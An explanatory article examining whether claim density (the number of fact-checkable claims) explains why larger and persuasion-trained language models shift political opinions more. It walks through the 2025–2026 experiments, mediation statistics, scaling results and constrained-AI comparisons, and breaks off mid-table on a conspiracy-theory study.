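# Claim density and the persuasion gains from larger and persuasion-trained AI models

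## What is claim density, and what would it mean for it to carry a persuasion gain?

Claim density is the number of fact-checkable claims an AI system makes in one conversation. Researchers use it to study AI persuasion, meaning how much people change their opinions after talking with a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots like ChatGPT. An LLM learns to predict what comes next in a passage by training on a very large body of text. Developers can then train or instruct it to hold conversations, including ones where it argues for a political position.

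Interest in the measure comes mostly from two projects. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) compared 19 LLMs and found that larger models, and models with extra training in persuasion, tended to shift people's opinions more. The more persuasive conversations also tended to contain more claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and Hewitt (2026) reported four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, in which AI systems out-persuaded expert humans. The experts included professional canvassers and world championship debaters. The researchers attributed the advantage to how quickly AI can deploy large amounts of information.

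Both results suggest that better models are more persuasive because they make more checkable claims, but the correlation alone does not establish this. A model that makes more claims may also write longer messages or answer objections better, and any of these could explain the gain. To judge how much of the gain the claims carry, it helps to know what the researchers counted, how they counted it, and how "carry" is measured.

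### What counts as a claim

A fact-checkable claim is a statement in a message that someone could check and find true or false. Take an invented example, in which an LLM argues that a town should make its buses free:

"I understand the worry about cost. Many people take the bus to work. But when Eastmere made its buses free in 2019, passenger numbers rose by 40 percent within a year, and the scheme cost the council £3 million, less than it spent on road repairs. Isn't a town fairer when everyone can get around it?"

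A reasonable count is four claims: that Eastmere made its buses free in 2019, that passenger numbers rose by 40 percent, that the scheme cost £3 million, and that this was less than the council spent on road repairs. The opening sentence expresses sympathy and the last one appeals to fairness, so neither adds to the count. The sentence about taking the bus to work could be checked, but it is common knowledge, and the 2025 study left such statements out. Another reader might merge the two statements about cost and count three claims. False claims count too, so the message would still contain four if Eastmere's passenger numbers had fallen.

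The word "density" is somewhat misleading because it suggests a rate, such as the number of claims per 100 words (about seven for the message above). Hackenburg and colleagues, who use the term "information density", define it as the number of claims in the whole conversation. Five messages like the one above would give a claim density of 20. A wordier model that used twice the text to make the same 20 claims would have the same claim density but half as many claims per 100 words.

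A conversation can therefore become denser if the AI packs more claims into each sentence, if it writes longer messages, or if the exchange lasts for more turns. These changes are quite different for the reader, but the count does not distinguish between them.

### The 2025 experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues ran three studies between December 2024 and May 2025 with English-speaking adults in the UK, recruited through Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants. They preregistered all three, filing their plans in advance. The studies produced 76,977 responses (29,560, 27,605 and 19,812) from 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once.

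Each participant received one of 707 political stances at random, for example that the UK should allow police to use live facial recognition in public spaces. Ten stances came from YouGov polls. The researchers assembled the other 697 from YouGov topics and from stances drafted by OpenAI's GPT-4o, removing unclear or irrelevant ones by hand. Participants rated the stance on three scales from 0 to 100: whether they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea (reverse-scored), and whether it would have good consequences.

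Each participant then talked with an LLM that the researchers had instructed to persuade them to support the stance, or to support it more strongly if they already agreed, without revealing this goal. Conversations lasted 2 to 10 turns. Participants could stop after two turns and still receive their fixed fee, but the average conversation lasted 7 turns and 9 minutes. Afterwards, they answered the same three questions again.

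A control group had no persuasive conversation. Most of its members chatted with an AI about a non-political subject, such as cats or working from home, but a fifth of the control group in the first study read a short non-political text instead. The persuasive effect is the average opinion of the people an AI tried to persuade minus the control group's average, measured afterwards in percentage points (pp) of the 0–100 scale. If the first group averaged 62 and the control group 53, the effect would be 9 pp, close to the 9.4 pp average across the conditions tested.

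The researchers also randomly varied which LLM each participant talked with, whether the model received information about the participant, and which of eight prompts (written instructions) set its approach.

| Prompt | What it had the model do |
|---|---|
| Information | Lead with facts, evidence and research findings, especially new ones |
| Deep canvassing | Draw out the person's views first, then argue |
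| Storytelling | Build the case around personal stories |
| Moral reframing | Tie the stance to the person's own moral values |
| Norms | Stress that other people, especially similar ones, agree |
| Debate | Argue like a professional advocate and rebut objections |
| Mega | Choose freely among the strategies above |
| Basic | Be as persuasive as possible, with no strategy given |

The participants were a convenience sample, not a cross-section of the British public, but weighting them to match the census on age, sex and education gave essentially the same results. Between 1.7 and 3.5 percent of people dropped out after assignment. Dropout was somewhat higher in certain conditions, and it was 10.6 percent among people who talked with the smallest model in the first study. The main results held when the researchers assumed that everyone who left had kept their original opinion.

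### Model scale and post-training

Developers build an LLM in stages. In pre-training, which uses most of the computation, the model learns to predict text from an enormous dataset. Model scale here means the amount of that computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are single steps of arithmetic. The models in the 2025 experiments ranged from about 7 × 10²¹ FLOPs for the smallest, Qwen1.5-0.5B, to roughly 5 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok-3-beta. The figures for the largest commercial models are outside estimates, because their developers do not publish them. The researchers compared models in factors of ten because the range is so wide.

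Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining to shape its behavior, such as teaching it to answer questions instead of merely continuing a text. Large commercial models usually differ from small ones in post-training as well as size, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of size. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore took a set of open models, which anyone can download and modify, and trained them all on the same 100,000 general conversations. These chat-tuned models differ mainly in scale. The researchers also used developer post-trained models, such as GPT-4.5 and Grok-3-beta, as their companies had trained them, by methods that vary and are not public.

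Persuasion post-training is further training meant specifically to make a model more persuasive. The researchers tried fine-tuning models on conversations that had shifted opinions. They also tried reward modelling, in which a second model scores several candidate replies and the system sends the highest-scoring one.

Scale, post-training and prompts are all levers in the sense of the 2025 paper's title, meaning that people can change them to make an AI more persuasive.

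### How the researchers counted

Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to extract claims because there were more than 91,000 conversations, too many for people to read. GPT-4o listed every fact-checkable claim in each message that an AI had written in a persuasive conversation, leaving out anything very obvious and keeping the place, date and source where the message gave them. It found 466,769 claims in 668,823 messages, or about 0.7 per message. GPT-4o worked on one message at a time, so it could count a claim twice if a model repeated it later in a conversation.

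With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, far more than the average. Longer conversations do not seem to explain this. In the third study, the GPT models averaged about 6.5 messages per conversation with the information prompt and 7.7 with deep canvassing, so the extra claims came from making more claims in each message.

To check GPT-4o's claim counts, the researchers hired two professional fact-checkers and gave them 198 messages, chosen so that GPT-4o's counts were spread evenly from 0 to 10. GPT-4o's counts correlated with the average of the two fact-checkers' counts at r = 0.87, where 1 would mean that the two sets of counts rise and fall in perfect step. GPT-4o's counts correlated at 0.93 with one fact-checker's and 0.69 with the other's, while the two fact-checkers' counts correlated with each other at 0.78. GPT-4o therefore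 agreed with the fact-checkers about as well as they agreed with each other, which is reassuring because it isn't always clear what counts as a claim.

But all 198 messages in the check came from the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, so it does not show how well the count works on text written by Llama or Grok. The check also compared single messages, not whole conversations. A conversation with 25 claims over six or seven messages has about four per message, well within the range that the fact-checkers saw. Messages with more than 10 claims fall outside that range, and nobody has confirmed that GPT-4o counts those correctly.

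A high correlation can also occur despite consistent errors. If GPT-4o found half of the claims in every message, r could still be close to 1, but each counted claim would appear to have twice the effect of a real one. Errors that grow with density would be a bigger problem. If GPT-4o missed a third of the claims in very dense messages and almost none in sparse ones, the densest conversations would seem to achieve their effect with fewer claims than they contained, which could hide diminishing returns from additional claims. Overcounting in dense messages could make returns seem to diminish when they don't.

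### Mediation in numbers

Statisticians call a variable a mediator when a cause produces some of its effect by changing that variable. For example, exercise lowers blood pressure partly by reducing weight, so weight is a mediator. Here the cause is a factor such as greater model size, the outcome is opinion change, and the proposed mediator is claim density.

In its simplest form the calculation needs two quantities. Let a be the number of claims that the lever adds to the average conversation, and let b be the number of percentage points that each additional claim adds to the persuasive effect. The gain that the claims carry is then a × b. Whatever remains of the total gain is the direct effect, meaning the part that reaches opinions by some route other than the number of claims:

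total gain = (a × b) + direct effect

Suppose a new post-training method raises a model's persuasive effect from 8 pp to 11 pp, a total gain of 3 pp. The average conversation goes from 5 claims to 9, so a = 4. If each additional claim adds 0.5 pp, the claims carry 4 × 0.5 = 2 pp, or two thirds of the gain. The remaining 1 pp is the direct effect, perhaps because the method also taught the model to answer objections more patiently.

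The term "direct" can mislead because it covers every route except the one under study. Those other routes may include better organized arguments, a friendlier tone or a more confident style.

If b is zero, a method can add many claims without them carrying any of the persuasion gain, so a higher claim count alone is not evidence of mediation. The carried part can also exceed the total gain. If the method in the example had added 10 claims, they would have carried 5 pp, and the direct effect would have to be −2 pp for the total to remain at 3 pp. That could happen if the model became more informative but also more tiresome to talk to.

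The formula also assigns every claim the same effect. If the first ten claims in a conversation added 0.5 pp each and all later ones 0.1 pp, then going from 5 claims to 9 would carry 2 pp, while going from 20 to 24 would carry only 0.4 pp. A single value of b, which most analyses estimate, averages over such differences and can give a poor forecast for models whose claim density is already very high.

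### Why randomizing the lever does not randomize the claims

Randomization solves part of the problem. If participants are randomly assigned to talk with the new or the old model, the two groups are alike on average in everything else. The total gain of 3 pp and the four added claims (a) are then sound estimates of the new model's effects.

The problem is b, because nobody assigned participants to receive 5 claims or 9. The number depended on the conversation, which participants influenced by deciding how long to stay and what to ask. *On the Use of Instrumental Variables in Mediation Analysis* (2022) explains that even when treatment is randomized, a common factor may affect both the mediator and the outcome. *Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis* (2026) likewise notes that randomization removes common causes of treatment and mediator, and of treatment and outcome, but not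 necessarily of mediator and outcome.

Interest in politics could plausibly affect both how many claims participants hear and how far they move. Suppose that half of the participants are curious, stay for ten turns, hear 12 claims and move by 10 points. The other half are in a hurry, leave after two turns, hear 4 claims and move by 4 points. The curious half moved 6 points more after hearing 8 more claims, or 0.75 pp per claim, but they may have moved further partly because they were listening more closely. If the true value is 0.5 pp, as in the earlier example, an analyst who uses 0.75 will calculate that the four added claims carry 4 × 0.75 = 3 pp, which is the entire gain, and will miss the real direct effect of 1 pp. The estimate per claim could also be too low, since skeptical participants might demand more evidence, hear more claims as a result and still not change their views.

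The standard calculation avoids this error only under an assumption called sequential ignorability. Small (2011), in *Mediation Analysis Without Sequential Ignorability*, describes this as assuming that the mediator is effectively random after accounting for the treatment and what the researchers measured about people beforehand. He adds that this is often implausible because the experiment does not randomize the mediator. Researchers cannot test the assumption directly, even in a randomized experiment, according to *Identification, Inference and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Mediation Effects* (2010), which instead recommends calculating how robust the results are to a hidden common cause.

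To reduce this problem, Hackenburg and colleagues averaged the number of claims and the opinions of everyone who received the same prompt, then compared the averages across the eight prompts rather than comparing individual participants. Prompts were assigned at random, so curious and hurried people were equally likely to receive each one. Their estimate of 0.30 pp for each additional claim comes from comparing these averages.

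The comparison cannot separate the effect of the claims from the effects of everything else that a prompt changes. The information prompt told the model to give a large number of facts, but also to cite specific studies and expert opinions, use analogies, address common misconceptions and avoid leaning on emotional appeals. Deep canvassing, at the other extreme, had the model spend its first messages asking questions. When the information prompt persuades more people, the cause may be the additional claims, the citations, or the fact that the model started arguing sooner. An estimate across prompts therefore combines the effect of a claim with the effects of whatever tends to accompany it.

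Statisticians have proposed ways around this, each with a drawback. One family of methods, which Small reviews and extends, uses the fact that a lever may add more claims for some kinds of people than for others. In the post-training example, suppose that the new model adds 6 claims in conversations with university graduates and 2 with everyone else, and that its total gain is 4 pp for graduates and 2 pp for the rest. If b and the direct effect are the same in both groups, the 4 additional claims must account for the 2 additional points, so b is 0.5 pp and the direct effect is 1 pp. This method doesn't require randomizing the claims, but it does depend on the two groups being alike in these ways. If graduates respond more to evidence, the answer is wrong, which is why Small also develops a way to measure how much such violations matter.

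The more convincing approach is to deliberately change the number of claims and measure the effect on persuasion. This is still difficult, because an AI that must make fewer claims will usually also write shorter messages and may argue differently in other ways.

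## Are larger models more persuasive, and do they make more claims?

In the 2025 experiments, larger models shifted opinions more, by about 1.6 percentage points for each tenfold increase in scale. It is harder to tell whether they did so by making more claims, because most of the evidence on that comes from a few commercial models that differ in post-training as well as scale.

### How persuasion rises with scale

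Hackenburg and colleagues estimated how persuasiveness changes with model scale. They first calculated the persuasive effect of each model separately, leaving out conversations that used persuasion post-training. This gave them 22 estimates for 17 models, because some models were used in more than one study. They then fitted a straight line relating persuasive effect to the logarithm of model scale, and checked whether a curve would predict the results better.

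The base-10 logarithm of scale rises by 1 each time scale grows tenfold, so the slope of the line is the average gain in persuasion for each such increase. Across all 17 models, the slope was 1.59 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 1.07 to 2.13.

That figure combines two groups of models. The ten chat-tuned models, built from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, had a slope of 1.83 pp (interval 1.42 to 2.25). The other seven, which were developer post-trained, had a slope of 0.32 pp (interval −1.18 to 1.85). That interval is compatible with no gain from scale and also with a gain as large as that of the chat-tuned models.

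Only the chat-tuned group isolates the effect of scale, as two versions of Qwen1.5-72B in the first study show. The researchers chat-tuned one version themselves, and Alibaba post-trained the other. Both had the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the same pre-training computation, but the chat-tuned version had a persuasive effect of 6.3 pp and Alibaba's version 8.7 pp. Post-training alone accounts for this 2.4 pp difference, which is larger than the gain the chat-tuned line gives for a tenfold increase in scale. Because each company uses its own post-training methods, such differences can hide the effect of scale or be mistaken for it when commercial models are compared.

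The outside estimates of the commercial models' scale also disagree. The paper's main table lists GPT-4o at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, but a table in the supplement lists it at about 1.5 × 10²⁶, four times as much. For the open models, the companies have published enough to calculate FLOPs as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (short pieces of text) in the pre-training data.

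The table below lists the first study's results for the ten chat-tuned models. The last column is the effect the fitted line gives for a model of that scale.

| Chat-tuned model | Model scale (FLOPs) | Persuasive effect (pp) | Effect on the line (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 7.2 × 10²¹ | 1.2 | 2.0 |
| Qwen 1.8B | 2.6 × 10²² | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen 4B | 5.8 × 10²² | 3.1 | 3.7 |
| Qwen 7B | 1.7 × 10²³ | 5.4 | 4.5 |
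| Qwen 14B | 3.4 × 10²³ | 4.9 | 5.1 |
| Llama 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 5.2 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 7.7 × 10²³ | 7.4 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 72B | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 | 6.1 |
| Llama 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 8.0 | 7.4 |
| Llama 405B | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 8.7 | 8.8 |

The line for these models is

effect ≈ 0.43 + 1.83 × log₁₀(C)

where C is the model scale in units of 10²¹ FLOPs. For Llama 405B, C is 36,450 and its logarithm is 4.56, so the line gives 0.43 + 1.83 × 4.56 = 8.8 pp, almost exactly the measured effect. Between the smallest and the largest model, scale grows about 5,000 times and the persuasive effect grows from 1.2 pp to 8.7 pp.

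The models scatter around the line partly because model scale combines the number of parameters with the amount of training text. Llama 8B and Qwen 32B have nearly the same scale, but Qwen 32B has four times as many parameters and Llama 8B trained on almost four times as much text. Qwen 32B was 2.1 pp more persuasive. This could mean that parameters matter more than text, or that Alibaba and Meta used different data. Chat-tuning holds post-training constant, but it cannot remove pre-training differences.

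Dropout does not seem to explain the slope, although dropout was highest for the smallest model. When the researchers counted everyone who dropped out as unpersuaded, the slope for the chat-tuned models was still 1.83 pp.

### A straight line or a curve?

If each tenfold increase in model scale adds the same amount of persuasiveness, still larger models should keep becoming more persuasive at that pace. If the gain shrinks with each increase, the models of 2025 may already have been close to a plateau.

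The researchers compared a line with a flexible curve using leave-one-out cross-validation, which fits each shape to all the estimates except one, checks how well it predicts the missing estimate, and repeats this for every estimate. Across all 17 models, the two predicted about equally well, with the line ahead by 0.5 points in total score (standard error 2.5). For the developer post-trained models, the line predicted somewhat better than the curve.

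For the chat-tuned models, the curve did better than the line by 2.5 points, with a standard error of 1.3. The researchers kept the line because this advantage was not statistically significant. That is a reasonable rule with only 12 estimates, but it is not strong evidence that the relationship is straight. The advantage is almost twice its standard error, and it seems to come from a pattern in the table: the three smallest models all fall below the line, several in the middle lie above it, and the largest is back on it. The persuasive effect rose by about 3 pp per tenfold increase in scale from Qwen 0.5B to Qwen 7B, compared with about 1.4 pp from Qwen 7B to Llama 405B. These comparisons between individual models are noisy, but they suggest that the gain shrinks as models grow.

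The slope of persuasion against model scale was 1.39 pp lower for developer post-trained models than for chat-tuned models, with an interval from 0.11 to 2.72 pp lower. One explanation is that different post-training methods blur the effect of scale. Another is that the return to scale flattens at the top, where most of the commercial models are. The experiments can't separate these explanations, because the largest chat-tuned model is about the same scale as GPT-4o on the lower of the two estimates. The researchers could not retrain GPT-4.5 or Grok-3 as they did the open models, so the clean comparison stops roughly where the most capable models of 2025 begin.

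Hackenburg and colleagues used the line through all 17 models to forecast that a model with ten times the computation of the frontier models of the time would gain 1.59 pp on top of a baseline of 10.6 pp, and one with a hundred times the computation would gain 3.19 pp. The slope for developer post-trained models would give only 0.3 pp and 0.6 pp, which should temper the forecast. Even the 3.19 pp forecast is smaller than the 3.5 pp difference they measured between two versions of GPT-4o with the same scale and different post-training.

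### Single messages and conversations

In an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, people read one AI-written political message instead of holding a conversation. Increasing model size yielded diminishing returns in persuasion (Hackenburg, Tappin, Röttger and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*).

"Diminishing returns" can mean two things here. A straight line on a logarithmic axis already implies diminishing returns in one sense, because each gain of 1.83 pp requires ten times as much computation as the one before. In a stricter sense, returns diminish when each tenfold increase in computation produces a smaller gain than the last. Only the second kind would appear as a curve in the analysis of the conversations.

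In the conversation study, Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that conversation could offer greater returns to scale than single messages. That would make sense if larger models are better at things that only a conversation allows, like answering an objection with a relevant fact. Their experiments include a small check, in which some participants read a 200-word persuasive message instead of talking with the AI. Messages by GPT-4o had an effect of 6.1 pp, and conversations with it had an effect 2.9 pp larger. For GPT-4.5, which is several times larger by most estimates, messages had an effect of 6.9 pp and conversations added 3.6 pp. The advantage of conversation was therefore 0.7 pp greater for the larger model, but the two comparisons come from different studies with different political issues, and a gap of that size could easily be due to chance.

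Returns to scale might also be steep at first and then shrink simply because a model has to write coherent text that stays on topic before it can persuade anyone. Very small models often fail at this, so any improvement makes them much more persuasive. Once a model does it reliably, getting better at it adds no further persuasion. The chat-tuned results fit this account. The gains were steepest among the smallest models, where people were also most likely to abandon the conversation. Accuracy, another part of basic competence, also improved. The researchers' automated fact-checker rated only 40 percent of Qwen 0.5B's claims as accurate, compared with 74 percent of Llama 405B's.

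If this explanation is right, much of the gain from scale has little to do with claim density, because a model that can't follow the conversation is unpersuasive however many checkable statements it makes. The gains among small models would also be a poor guide to what happens when developers make an already fluent model ten times larger.

### Do larger models make more claims?

The direct test would compare the number of claims per conversation across the ten chat-tuned models, as the researchers did for persuasive effects. The main text of the paper plots the accuracy of claims against model scale, but not their number. It gives claim counts by prompt, for frontier models and for reward modelling. In their discussion, Hackenburg and colleagues write that scale increased persuasion "insomuch as" it increased information density. This leaves open how much scale increased information density.

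The averages from the first study put a rough upper limit on Llama 405B's average number of claims. In the first conversation, each participant talked with one of 13 models, from Qwen 0.5B to GPT-4o. The average number of claims ranged from 1.6 with the deep canvassing prompt to 8.9 with the information prompt, and was about 4 over all eight prompts. Llama 405B took part in about a fifth of these conversations, so it could have averaged at most about 20 claims, even if the other models had made none.

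The true figure must be well below this limit, but even 20 claims would not explain the whole gain from scale. Llama 405B was 7.5 pp more persuasive than Qwen 0.5B. At the researchers' average estimate across prompts of 0.30 pp per claim, the larger model would have needed about 25 more claims per conversation to account for that gap. Either each claim added more persuasion in this comparison than in the comparison between prompts, or something else produced part of the gain.

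A second check compares the mixed group of models with GPT-4o alone. In the third study, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o averaged about 3.9 claims over all eight prompts, almost the same as the mixed group in the first study. About half of the mixed group's conversations were with models that had a sixth of GPT-4o's scale or less, so the group should have made clearly fewer claims if claim density rose steeply with scale.

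This evidence is only suggestive, for two reasons. The first conversation in study 1 covered ten political issues, while study 3 drew on 697, and some issues may lead models to make more factual claims than others. GPT-4o also had different post-training from the chat-tuned models, which could have reduced the number of claims it made regardless of its scale.

Claim counts differ much more among frontier models. The table gives results from the third study for three models in order of scale. The figures include all conversations, about half of which used reward modelling.

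| Model | Model scale (FLOPs, estimated) | Claims, information prompt | Claims, other prompts | Effect, information prompt (pp) | Effect, other prompts (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 10.9 | 2.9 | 10.4 | 8.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 22.3 | 8.3 | 15.5 | 10.5 |
| Grok-3-beta | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 35.3 | 13.0 | 11.8 | 9.0 |

Claim density rises with scale in both columns. The counts seem stable across studies. In the second study, GPT-4.5 averaged 21.2 claims with the information prompt and 8.0 with the other prompts, while GPT-4o averaged 11.6 and 2.8.

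This evidence still doesn't justify attributing the rise to scale, because it covers only three models from two companies, and their post-training is not public. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o has the same estimated scale as the August 2024 version, but it made more claims than GPT-4.5 with both kinds of prompt. A model can therefore make far more claims without any increase in scale.

Grok-3 also doesn't fit well with the idea that larger models persuade more because they make more claims. With the other prompts, it made about ten more claims per conversation than the August 2024 version of GPT-4o but was only 0.5 pp more persuasive, a difference that chance could explain. With the information prompt, it made 13 more claims than GPT-4.5 and was 3.7 pp less persuasive. GPT-4.5 fits better, since it made more claims than the older GPT-4o and was more persuasive with both kinds of prompt.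 But the comparison includes so few models that one exception matters a great deal.

### A newer model in 2026

A more recent experiment produced a higher rate of claims, which might suggest that newer models include more information. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested whether people resist an AI's arguments more when they know they are talking with an AI, or that it intends to persuade them. In July 2026, 1,500 UK adults talked with a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra. The chatbot argued for one of 60 political stances from the 2025 experiments, using the 2025 information prompt word for word.

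The researchers also counted claims with the 2025 procedure and found 12,681 in 6,324 messages, or 2.01 per message. The newer chatbot therefore made almost three times as many claims per message as the average of 0.70 in the 2025 experiments. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr consider the newer model the most obvious explanation, but they warn that this was not a controlled comparison between models and that they cannot be certain the model caused the difference.

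The warning deserves more weight than the headline figure because the prompts also differ. The 0.70 claims per message is an average over all the models and all eight prompts in the 2025 experiments, including deep canvassing and moral reframing, which led models to make very few claims. The 2026 chatbot used only the information prompt, which produced the most claims in every 2025 study. A fairer comparison is with 2025 models given the same prompt. In the third study, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o made 10.9 claims per conversation with the information prompt. The GPT models averaged about 6.5 messages in those conversations, so this is roughly 1.7 claims per message. The same calculation gives about 3.4 for GPT-4.5. The 2026 figure of 2.01 lies between them, so most or all of the apparent increase could come from the prompt.

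The result changes again if we count claims per conversation. The 2026 chatbot made about 8.5 claims in the average conversation and 7 in the median one, fewer than any of the frontier models in the third study made with the information prompt. This is partly because the conversations were shorter. Participants could have at most six rounds with the chatbot, compared with ten in 2025, and it sent 4.2 messages on average. A model can therefore make more claims per message than another but fewer per conversation.

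The 2026 persuasion results do not fill the gap either. Among participants who saw no disclosure, support for the assigned stance rose by 12.6 points, but this is a before-and-after change and is not comparable with the 2025 persuasive effects. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also chose their 60 stances because people had been relatively easy to persuade on them in 2025. They give no figure for the scale of GPT-5.6 Terra, so its claim count and persuasiveness cannot be used to extend the 2025 scaling line.

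## What happens when the number of claims is deliberately cut?

Two 2026 studies restricted what an AI could write, which tests the effect of claims more directly than comparing models or prompts does. In one, AI systems had to write as briefly and as slowly as human debaters, and their lead over the debaters disappeared. In the other, researchers told an AI arguing against conspiracy theories either to keep its answers short or to avoid facts altogether. Short answers worked at least as well as long ones, but avoiding facts reduced the AI's effect by about two thirds. Neither study changed only the number of claims, so each result has more than one possible explanation.

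### The contest with expert persuaders

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reported the four experiments with canvassers and debaters mentioned at the start. The experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026 with participants from Prolific. The first three measured opinions on ten UK policy stances, and the fourth measured donations to a charity. The opinion experiments followed much the same procedure as those of 2025, with conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes.

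When a participant arrived, a web platform randomly matched them with an AI or with a human persuader who was online. Participants were not told which they were talking to. The researchers recruited several groups of human persuaders and paid them bonuses, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the best persuaders outside the group of random laypeople.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Persuasive effect (pp) |
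|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | Came through a four-round persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Seven days' notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 21 days' notice, about 8 paid hours of research, 5 practice conversations | 8.3 |
| Coached elite debaters | 43 | The same, plus about 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |

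All the debaters had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and they chose the ten stances themselves. For the second experiment, 43 of them returned and trained with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practice against it, see how much each of their earlier conversations had persuaded the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point.

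The experiments used Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as AI persuaders. In the three opinion experiments, all of them had instructions to persuade with information, the strategy that had worked best in 2025. Their average effect was about 13 percentage points, well above that of every human group. In the first two experiments, the highest estimate for any individual human was 9.9 points, for a coached debater.

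### Holding the AI to human length and speed

In the first experiment, the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write, while the AI's averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second. To test whether these differences explained the AI's lead, the researchers added a constrained AI to the second experiment, with targets of 51 words and 92 seconds per message.

The delay was easy to impose, because the platform could simply hold each reply back. Length was harder. Models that the researchers told to write about 51 words often wrote more or fewer, so the researchers corrected the instruction every day. The new target was

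target = (E − p × M) / (1 − p)

where E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations already completed. If E is 51 words and a model has averaged 61 words over the first 40 percent of its conversations, the next target is (51 − 0.4 × 61) / 0.6, or about 44 words. The method matches the average length and not the length of each message, and the final averages were 55 words and 92 seconds.

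The unconstrained AI was 4.1 pp more persuasive than the coached debaters (95 percent interval 2.5 to 5.7), while the constrained AI was no more persuasive than they were (difference 0.0 pp, −1.7 to 1.6). In a direct comparison of the two AI versions, the constraint lowered persuasive effect by 4.2 pp (2.8 to 5.5). The constrained AI made about 12 claims per conversation, compared with about 37 for the unconstrained AI.

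If the loss of 25 claims explained the whole drop, each claim would account for about 0.17 pp, a little more than half the 2025 estimate of 0.30 pp. But there are good reasons to think length and speed also had effects.

The messages became about 80 percent shorter, and the number of claims fell by about two thirds. If the conversations had a similar number of messages, the constrained AI made more claims per 100 words, perhaps 70 percent more. Most of what it cut was the text around the claims, such as explanations of why a fact matters, examples, and answers to the other person's points. Cutting that text could weaken an argument even if every claim stayed in.

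Speed may also matter. A person talking with the constrained AI spends about nine minutes waiting in a conversation with six replies. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the normal AI's long, rapid messages may leave people less chance to evaluate its claims and think of counterarguments. If so, an AI would be less persuasive if it sent the same words more slowly.

The comparison with the debaters gives another reason for caution. After coaching, the debaters made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, or 54 percent more, which implies a rise from roughly 3 to between 4 and 5. The constrained AI made about 12, more than twice as many, but only tied with them. At 0.30 pp per claim, the seven or so additional claims should have put it about 2 pp ahead, slightly more than the interval allows. Either those claims were less persuasive than the 2025 estimate suggests, or the debaters made up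 for them in some other way.

The debaters made 1.6 more claims after the coaching, so it could have tested the effect of adding claims. Their persuasive effect rose by 1.0 pp (−0.5 to 2.5). But at 0.30 pp per claim, the extra claims would add only 0.5 pp, far too little for the experiment to detect, and the debaters also wrote 19 percent more words per message.

### What participants noticed

Participants also rated their conversation partner on seven scales from 0 to 100. The constraint lowered ratings of the partner's argument strength and of how much participants had learned by about 11.8 points each. Feeling understood fell by 6.8 points and enjoyment by 6.4. The partner's rating for seeming human rose by 7.5 points, as one would expect from shorter, slower replies.

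Hackenburg and colleagues had predicted this pattern. If the AI persuades through information, limiting its output should mainly make it seem less informative, with less effect on how warm it seems. The ratings fit that account, but they are weaker evidence than they appear, because people who have just changed their minds may call the arguments strong because they were persuaded. The researchers raise a similar concern about the ratings in their donation experiment, which may partly reflect a general sense of having been convinced.

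Even taken at face value, the ratings don't isolate the effect of the number of claims. A 294-word message can teach more than a 55-word one because it contains more facts or because it explains the same facts better. Ratings for feeling understood and enjoyment also fell more than half as much as the informational ratings, so the constrained AI was less pleasant to talk to as well.

The researchers also support their account with regressions that include both claims and words, and with the relationship between claims and persuasion across all their conditions, but they did not randomly assign the number of claims in either analysis. They also say they cannot tell from their data why claims would help. Each claim might add a little persuasion. A longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that suits a particular person. Or people might treat the number of arguments as a sign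 that the case is strong, without weighing each one. The effect of cutting claims would depend on which explanation is right. If most of the persuasion comes from one well-chosen argument, an AI could drop many of its other claims and lose little persuasion.

### Fewer words and fewer facts against conspiracy theories

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) restricted an AI's messages in conversations about conspiracy theories. They had earlier found that such conversations could substantially reduce belief in the theories, and they wanted to know which features mattered. Across two experiments with 2,193 US adults, each participant described a conspiracy theory they believed and why they believed it. An AI summarized the belief in a sentence, and participants rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that it was true, both before and after talking with the AI.

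The first experiment, with 1,290 people, used GPT-4 and three rounds of conversation. The researchers assigned participants at random to a baseline condition, in which the AI tried to talk them out of the belief with reasons and evidence, or to one of seven variations. Three of these changed what the AI wrote:

- In the Concise condition, the prompt also told the AI to keep its responses "as short as possible while still being persuasive".
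- In the Just-the-Facts condition, the AI's goal was to inform people accurately about the evidence instead of persuading them.
- In the No Facts condition, the AI had to persuade without rationality, counterevidence, critical thinking or alternative explanations, though it could still say that the theory was false.

GPT-4.1 then extracted the specific factual claims from each message, whether true or false. It counted many definitions and background remarks, some of which the 2025 procedure would have skipped as too obvious, so the counts are not directly comparable with those from the political experiments.

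| Condition | AI words per conversation | Claims per conversation | Claims per 100 words | Fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1,226 | 26.2 | 2.1 | 10.9 |
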